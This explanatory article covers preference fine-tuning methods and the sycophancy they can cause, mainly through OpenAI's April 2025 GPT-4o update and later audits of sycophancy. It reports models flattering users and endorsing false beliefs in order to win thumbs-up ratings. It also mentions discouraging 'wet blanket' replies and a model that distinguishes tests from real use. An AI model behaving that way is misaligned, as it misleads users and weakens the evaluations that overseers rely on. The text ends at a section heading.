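# How fine-tuning on human or AI preferences can introduce new problems into a deployed model

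## How preference feedback changes a trained model

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model using records of which answers people, or other AI models, judged better. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually a round of training on example answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT. Developers also repeat preference fine-tuning on models already in use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch. The one in April 2025 made the model flatter users so noticeably that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

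Training on people's judgements can teach a model behaviour that nobody asked for, as it did with flattery at OpenAI. The easiest way to see how is to follow one prompt through the process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and prints two models' answers to the question of what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed.

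### From pretraining to a preference pair

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The reinforcement-learning literature calls the resulting model a policy. For any prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, and it answers by sampling from that distribution.

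A pretrained model continues text, though, and an answer is only one possible continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and a calendar entry for 2009. GPT-3, the pretrained model underneath InstructGPT, did worse on the pumpkin question. It answered that pumpkins are strong magnets, so the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in and the ball would bounce off.

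Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model trains on these answers with the same next-token objective. After this training, it replies to prompts in the form of an answer. Developers then freeze a copy of the model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure later drift against it.

Developers could keep collecting written answers, but good ones are slow to write and sometimes beyond the annotator's ability. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, argues for comparisons instead, because people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't have written it. A comparison also shows the model an answer to avoid, which a written example can't do.

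The developers sample several answers to the pumpkin question and show them to an annotator. Suppose one answer says the pumpkin will almost certainly burst, another says the result depends on many factors and nobody can be sure, and the annotator prefers the cautious one. That judgement becomes a preference pair, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing answer. The pair doesn't record why the annotator chose that answer. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

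### From pairs to a reward

A pile of pairs covers only the answers somebody happened to compare. To score new answers, developers need a rule that turns comparisons into numbers, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,A)$ is a number that represents how good $A$ is as an answer to $x$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of preferring $A$. If $A$'s reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three points higher, 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change these probabilities.

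The reward model learns these numbers. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model and swap its output layer for one that produces a single score. They then train it to make the following loss small, averaged over all the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. The loss is large when the model scores the loser above the winner, and it shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's.

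To test how well reward models predict preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into groups and trained models on all but one group at a time. The models' accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the left-out group. This is roughly as good as one could hope for, because the annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. On about a quarter of comparisons, they had no shared judgement for a model to learn.

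Preferences may not fit on a single scale. Lambert points out that they drift over time, depend on how a question is framed, and can even be circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The reward model's single score has to combine honesty, tone, format and length, along with the effects of the annotator's culture and the layout of the rating screen. If annotators preferred a cautious answer because it was longer, the reward model may well have learned to score longer answers higher.

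### From a reward to a changed model

The last step changes the policy so that its answers earn more reward. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ means average) over prompts from the training set $D$ and answers drawn from the policy $\pi$. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model. It measures drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. The divergence is zero when the two models match, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers the reference model rarely produced. A larger weight $\beta$ strengthens the penalty and keeps the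 policy closer to the reference model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves too far from the original model. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the policy's answers differ too much from them. Without the penalty, the policy could also end up giving a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

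The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides each product by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that in the pumpkin example the reference model gives the direct answer 90% of the time and the cautious one 10%, and that the cautious answer's reward is one point higher. The new policy then gives the cautious answer 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 94% with $\beta = 0.2$. Under Bradley-Terry, a one-point lead means that an annotator would choose the cautious answer only 73% of the time. The optimal policy therefore doesn't reproduce the annotators' split, and can go well past it when $\beta$ is small.

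Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but they invert $\beta$, so a larger value means more optimisation. They note that the solution describes an ideal case in which each prompt's answers are adjusted separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. This is often useful. For example, InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. But unwanted habits may spread in the same way.

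### The methods in use

Nobody can add up $Z(x)$ over every possible answer, so developers approximate the solution.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, draws answers from the current policy, scores them, and makes those that did better than expected more likely. It clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this clipping to remove the incentive for overly large updates.

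PPO needs a second network, the critic, to estimate what score to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their scores as the baseline. This saves a network typically as large as the policy.

Best-of-N selection draws $N$ answers from the model, scores them all with the reward model and returns the top one, without changing the model's weights. A larger $N$ favours high reward more strongly, much as a smaller $\beta$ does.

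Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to learn from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so it can use feedback such as a thumbs-up without needing pairs of answers. In their experiments on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, which trains on pairs.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the policy itself: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from preference pairs:

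$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Training makes the winner more likely relative to the reference model and the loser less likely, with the most weight on pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO and GRPO keep sampling new answers as the policy changes. DPO is simpler to run, but it offers no protection against bad labels, because the policy learns any quirk in the pairs directly and there is no separate reward model to inspect.

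### Whose judgement it is

Annotators work for pay and follow written instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test, and its researchers answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of these contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, as shaped by the researchers' instructions. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to limit cost. The contractors hadn't written most of the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted.

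Users give feedback during ordinary use, by clicking a thumbs-up or choosing between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. This feedback is plentiful and cheap to collect, and it comes from people who know what they wanted. But they have no instructions on what to reward, and someone who asked a question because they didn't know the answer will find it hard to notice a wrong one.

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers, usually against criteria written by people. Training on its outputs is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The mathematics above is the same for all three sources of feedback, but depending on the source, the reward represents the opinion of a stranger following instructions, a customer's reaction, or another model's application of a rubric.

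### Why developers accept the risk

In an early study, Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked the new model about as much as the forty who had, so the gain wasn't limited to that original group. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a unit equal to a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

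InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 was uneven. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less toxic without that instruction and much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

Practice has changed since then. Lambert's book, which covers work up to September 2026, describes preference tuning as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code works. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts with written answers and 33,000 with rankings. Many developers now train several specialist models and distil them into one. NVIDIA used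 more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers still use preference data because a program can check a proof but can't tell whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind, and these qualities are a large part of what people notice in a product.

### Where a new problem can enter

Problems can begin with the preference labels. When asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, InstructGPT began, "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen". It then discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density, and said only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came from their instructions to reward epistemic humility (admitting what one doesn't know). Annotators may have favoured hedged answers as a result, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing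 the instructions and retraining, so it remains a plausible guess. If it is right, the model learned to hedge too much even though everyone involved did their job.

Even when the labels are sound, a reward model may learn to reward a feature that merely accompanied the better answers. Commercial products also rarely use just one reward. OpenAI describes combining signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among others, and says their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. Adding a useful signal to such a mixture dilutes the existing ones.

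The optimiser can also turn a slight bias in the reward into a dominant behaviour, as in the invented pumpkin example. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure amplifies a bias but doesn't create it. That seems right for behaviour the reward favours, but it fits another of InstructGPT's problems less well. After PPO, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and on French-to-English translation, though presumably no annotator had preferred worse reading. Increasing $\beta$, the obvious remedy, lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored two of the reading scores. Mixing some pretraining text into the updates worked better but didn't fully solve the problem. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves overall, but a small overall movement can still damage a particular skill.

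Developers also reuse model outputs as training data. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning draws on answers "written by humans or existing models", and Tülu 3's examples came largely from other companies' models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built about 800,000 training examples for its reasoning model, R1, by filtering answers from a version already partway through reinforcement learning. If a model has picked up an odd habit and the filter doesn't screen for it, the next model trains on answers that show the habit, possibly long after the original preference data is gone.

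The last step is release testing, which can't introduce a behaviour into a model but determines whether it reaches the public. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and small trials with real users. These tests can miss a behaviour that none of them measures, or one that the trial measures with the same signal that caused it. For example, a model that has learned to collect thumbs-up ratings will tend to pass a trial that counts them.

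A problem counts as new here if it was absent, or rarer, before the update. Comparing the model before and after can show that the update didn't cause a problem. For example, Ouyang and colleagues also asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered theories about the brain leaving its meditative state. But GPT-3 had accepted it too, replying with something about the taste of enlightenment, so preference training didn't create this kind of error. The hedging about the pumpkin is a better candidate for a new problem, though one answer from each model can't establish a rate.

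An update can stay close to the reference model in its KL penalty and still differ from the previous release in ways users notice at once. OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, followed by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In a pipeline like that, the reference model is the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts, which need not be the previous release.

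## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI meant the April update to give GPT-4o a more intuitive default personality. It expected users to notice little and didn't announce the change in advance. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday the 28th it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old model back first and paying users were due to follow on the 29th.

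OpenAI published two explanations that week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, describes the training and release checks in detail.

### What the model did

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the updated model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. When one Reddit user told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication, the reply included "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025).

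Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. If someone is furious with a relative, a sycophantic model may agree that the relative is as bad as they think, without paying them any compliments.

The examples that circulated were the ones people found shocking enough to share, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model was sycophantic. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or the one before it. The earlier version was probably sycophantic too. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and in March Altman and other executives had received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*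 (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. It seems likely that the April update made an existing tendency much worse and that the rollback returned users to the milder form.

### What changed in training

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and fresher data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

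Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't said what that signal consists of or how much weight each signal had.

Two changes can each pass a test on their own and still fail when combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher.

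- Give the thumbs signal 20% of the total weight, and the candid answer still leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ points.
- Leave the thumbs signal out, but let some other change narrow the primary reward's lead from 1 point to 0.4. The candid answer again leads by 0.4.
- Make both changes, and the lead becomes $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 2 = -0.08$, so the flattering answer now earns more.

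An engineer who tested the changes separately would approve both. The final gap needn't be large, since optimisation can amplify it, as in the pumpkin example.

### How good is the causal account?

The rollback is decent evidence that something in the update was responsible, since the behaviour got sharply worse when the update arrived and OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. But the rollback removed every change at once, so it doesn't show which ones were responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with one change left out at a time (an ablation), and it doesn't report doing this in either post. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part".

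OpenAI's explanation also changed between the posts. On 29 April the company named a single cause, short-term feedback. On 2 May it listed several changes, including a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it has seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is still the most likely cause. It is the only one of the named changes that directly rewards the model for pleasing people, and other companies have had trouble when training on user signals. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the update would have been fine without this reward, or whether the reward would have done any damage without the other changes.

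### Why the release checks missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations run a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The update's results generally looked good, including on the tests of behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests used to decide on release tracked it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

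The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, and a person who wants encouragement for a bad plan isn't malicious. They did include high-stakes questions about suicide and health, which might have caught something like the medication reply, but OpenAI doesn't report how the update scored on them. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (confidently invented facts) and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, was for frontier models and risky new products, and a personality update to a year-old model presumably counted as neither.

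The expert testers came closest to identifying the sycophancy. They are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well and spend a lot of time talking to each candidate model, a procedure OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI, the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

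The New York Times later published a more critical account. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. OpenAI wrote its account within days, when memories were fresh, but it had an obvious interest in saying it had missed a vague hint rather than a clear warning. If the newspaper is right, the main failure was the decision to release the model, and better detection alone wouldn't have prevented it.

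The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and OpenAI compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, using thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and in The Decoder's account HH won because people came back more often. This was weak evidence about sycophancy, because the trial counted the same thumbs ratings that the new reward had trained the model to earn. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting effects that build up slowly, such as users growing tired of compliments they liked at first. In its first post, OpenAI admits that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

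OpenAI had good offline scores and positive feedback from trial users, but a few expert testers were uneasy about the model. It launched the update on the strength of the user signals, and later called this "the wrong call". Counting how many checks were favourable made the case for release look stronger than it was. The offline tests hadn't measured sycophancy, and the A/B test couldn't distinguish a flattering model from a better one. Only the expert testers could notice the difference.

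### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results are good. If OpenAI had followed this rule in April, the testers' doubts could have stopped the update.

The company also said it would:

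- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline and A/B tests more generally
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase, so that interested users could comment before launch
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations

OpenAI planned to keep using feedback in training but to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also planned to adjust training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It wanted to let users choose among several default personalities, arguing that no single default could suit 500 million people.

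### Measuring sycophancy since then

In August 2025, OpenAI reported measuring sycophancy in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document it published about the model's testing. OpenAI wrote that a system prompt is easy to change but has less effect than further training. For GPT-5, it therefore scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, and used the score as a reward in training.

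The GPT-5 system card reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also compared the fast model with GPT-4o on real traffic in early A/B tests. In these preliminary results, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card doesn't explain what a score of 0.145 means in practice. Its comparison is with the GPT-4o in use that summer, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the April version was.

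Training on a sycophancy score and then reporting one can hide a problem. If the grader overlooks subtle flattery, training removes the obvious kind but doesn't penalize the subtle kind. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and argues that targeting the specific bad behaviour won't work in the long term, though it grants that making sycophancy less blatant was a large improvement for now. The drop in sycophancy in real traffic is somewhat reassuring, but only if OpenAI's count could catch flattery that the training score missed.

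OpenAI's later system cards are harder to compare. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, which has become the closest thing to a regular measure of sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 card for the models that ordinary ChatGPT users now get, has no section on sycophancy. It does report the share of the model's messages that complied with policy in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. For emotional reliance, this was 98.9% for the previous ChatGPT model and 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference OpenAI doesn't count as statistically significant. These figures can't be compared with the earlier series of scores that began with GPT-4o's 0.145, because a model can be sycophantic, for example by praising a terrible business plan, without encouraging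 users to depend on it.

The same card describes a decision somewhat like the one in April 2025, in that OpenAI again gave more weight to a live trial than to a warning from another check. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor, with 90.1% of messages complying compared with 96.7%. OpenAI released it anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. In its favour, this time the live experiment looked for bad responses, where the earlier one had counted signs of approval, and OpenAI published the regression. The new model also still beat the 83.9% scored on the same test by the first GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had introduced only three months earlier. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)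 reported that its newest flagship model had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation: mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures sycophancy with an automated audit in which one model holds thousands of simulated conversations with another. When it audited OpenAI's models in 2025, it was somewhat concerned about sycophancy and misuse in every model except o3, a reasoning model. It tested the versions available in early summer, after OpenAI had rolled back the April update.

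Anthropic's current open-source tool, Petri 2.0, scores each behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. The score combines how often the behaviour occurs with how severe it is, so it isn't a percentage. According to the news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (April 2026), Opus 4.7 scored about the same for sycophancy as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Anthropic made this comparison itself, using its own tool. Its expert testers nevertheless found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", meaning that it gives way when a user objects. Here too, the testers noticed something that barely showed in the scores.

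Newer Claude models appear less sycophantic, possibly with a side effect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies (too discouraging, dismissive or moralising) had become slightly more common. Measuring sycophancy alone would have missed that increase. Sonnet 5 also seems largely able to distinguish internally between tests and real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects of this on the model's behaviour so far, but it makes good audit scores a little harder to trust. The following month, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit, which covers many behaviours besides sycophancy.

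### What became of GPT-4o

The restored GPT-4o was still available more than nine months after the scandal. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after loud protests. Some users had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Their protests suggest that the thumbs ratings had not simply misled OpenAI about what people like. Many users found the April version unbearable, but some wanted a warm and agreeable model and had presumably been rating it accordingly.

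OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users chose it each day. A few days earlier, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users trying to recreate it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface after that.

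## How a small preference for agreement becomes a large change in behaviour

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't explain how a modest preference for agreeable answers could produce such a noticeably sycophantic model. Researchers already suspected that preference data contributed to sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five leading AI assistants, all trained on human feedback, were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. To look for a cause, the researchers examined hh-rlhf, a set of human comparisons released by Anthropic. They fitted a statistical model to predict which of two answers people preferred from the features of both. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward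 models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

The data rewarded both agreement and truth, and it wasn't clear when training would strengthen one rather than the other. Shapira and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, either stated outright ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or implied by the question ("why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?"). For each answer $y$ to such a prompt $x$, they set $A(x,y)=1$ if the answer endorses the belief and $0$ if it corrects it. A policy's sycophancy is the average probability that it endorses the belief. This measure leaves out ordinary mistakes, where the model gets a fact wrong without any hint from the user.

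### From 60% to 94%

One prompt in their experiments asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that the user thinks the answer is yes. (It can't.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has only two possible answers, one agreeing and one correcting. The reference model agrees 20% of the time, and annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between the two rewards is then

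$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405.$$

The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The odds of agreement start at $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and training multiplies them by $\exp(0.405/\beta) = 1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds become 0.375, and the model agrees 27% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the model agrees 94% of the time. Shapira and colleagues use the inverse of this $\beta$, so the second case is $\beta = 10$ in their notation.

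| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 65% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 37% |

The annotators' preference is the same 60/40 split in every column. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so 0.1 is not a special value. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

### The covariance result

Real prompts have an enormous number of possible answers, and the agreeing ones don't all earn the same reward. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers the general case:

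$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The left side is the change in the rate of agreement. The covariance on the right is positive when agreeing answers have a larger $e^{r/\beta}$ on average than correcting ones, with each answer weighted by its probability under the reference model. So training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when agreement is over-represented among the answers training favours.

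Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the right side simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $p$ is the reference model's rate of agreement, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the muscle example with $\beta = 1$, set the correcting answer's reward to zero. Then $m_1 = 1.5$, $m_0 = 1$ and $Z = 0.2\times 1.5 + 0.8\times 1 = 1.1$. The change is $0.16\times 0.5/1.1$, or about 7 points, which takes 20% to 27%.

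Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor $p(1-p)$ that the effect nearly vanishes when the reference model is confident, since $p$ is then close to 0 or 1. This holds for gentle training, but confidence gives little protection under strong optimisation. In the second row of the table, a model that endorsed the error in one of every hundred answers endorses it in more than a third of them after training.

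When $\beta$ is large, training changes the model only slightly and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The probability of agreement then changes by roughly $p(1-p)\,\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. A developer can therefore predict the direction of the change without training anything, by sampling answers of both kinds, scoring them and comparing their average rewards.

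Average rewards can mislead under stronger optimisation. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% are so charming that they score 5. The mean gap is $0.05 - 1 = -0.95$, which favours correction. Starting from 20% agreement, training with $\beta = 2$ lowers agreement to 14%. But with stronger optimisation, at $\beta = 0.5$, the rare charming answers account for most of $m_1$, and agreement rises to 88%. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would expect agreement to fall.

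### Which comparisons create the gap

If optimisation only amplifies what the reward favours, the gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers has to come from the annotators' comparisons, and only comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correcting one can produce it. Bradley-Terry uses differences between rewards, so adding three points to the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt would change the predictions for these mixed pairs but not for pairs of two agreeing or two correcting answers. Comparisons of two agreeing answers can teach the reward model which is better written, but not whether agreeing beats correcting.

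Shapira and colleagues therefore measure bias only on mixed pairs. They calculate the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, for each pair and average them over all the prompt's mixed pairs. If Bradley-Terry fits the preferences exactly and the data is unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap. With one answer of each kind and a 60% preference, the average is 0.405, as before.

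Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have negative average log-odds, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of being chosen over a correction, and the remaining tenth, which are terrible, each have a 1% chance. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds is about −0.09, so the mean gap slightly favours correction.

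Preferences that don't fit Bradley-Terry, such as circular ones, can also give the bias and the gap opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive bias still produces a positive gap if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. This condition is fairly strict, since for a bias of 0.405, with all preference probabilities between 10% and 90%, the average error on mixed pairs has to stay below about 3.6 percentage points.

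This bias is towards whatever the user believes. If one user says a policy works and another says it fails, annotators may favour the answer that agrees with the user in both cases, so balancing the dataset between the two opinions wouldn't remove the bias.

### Whether real comparisons are biased

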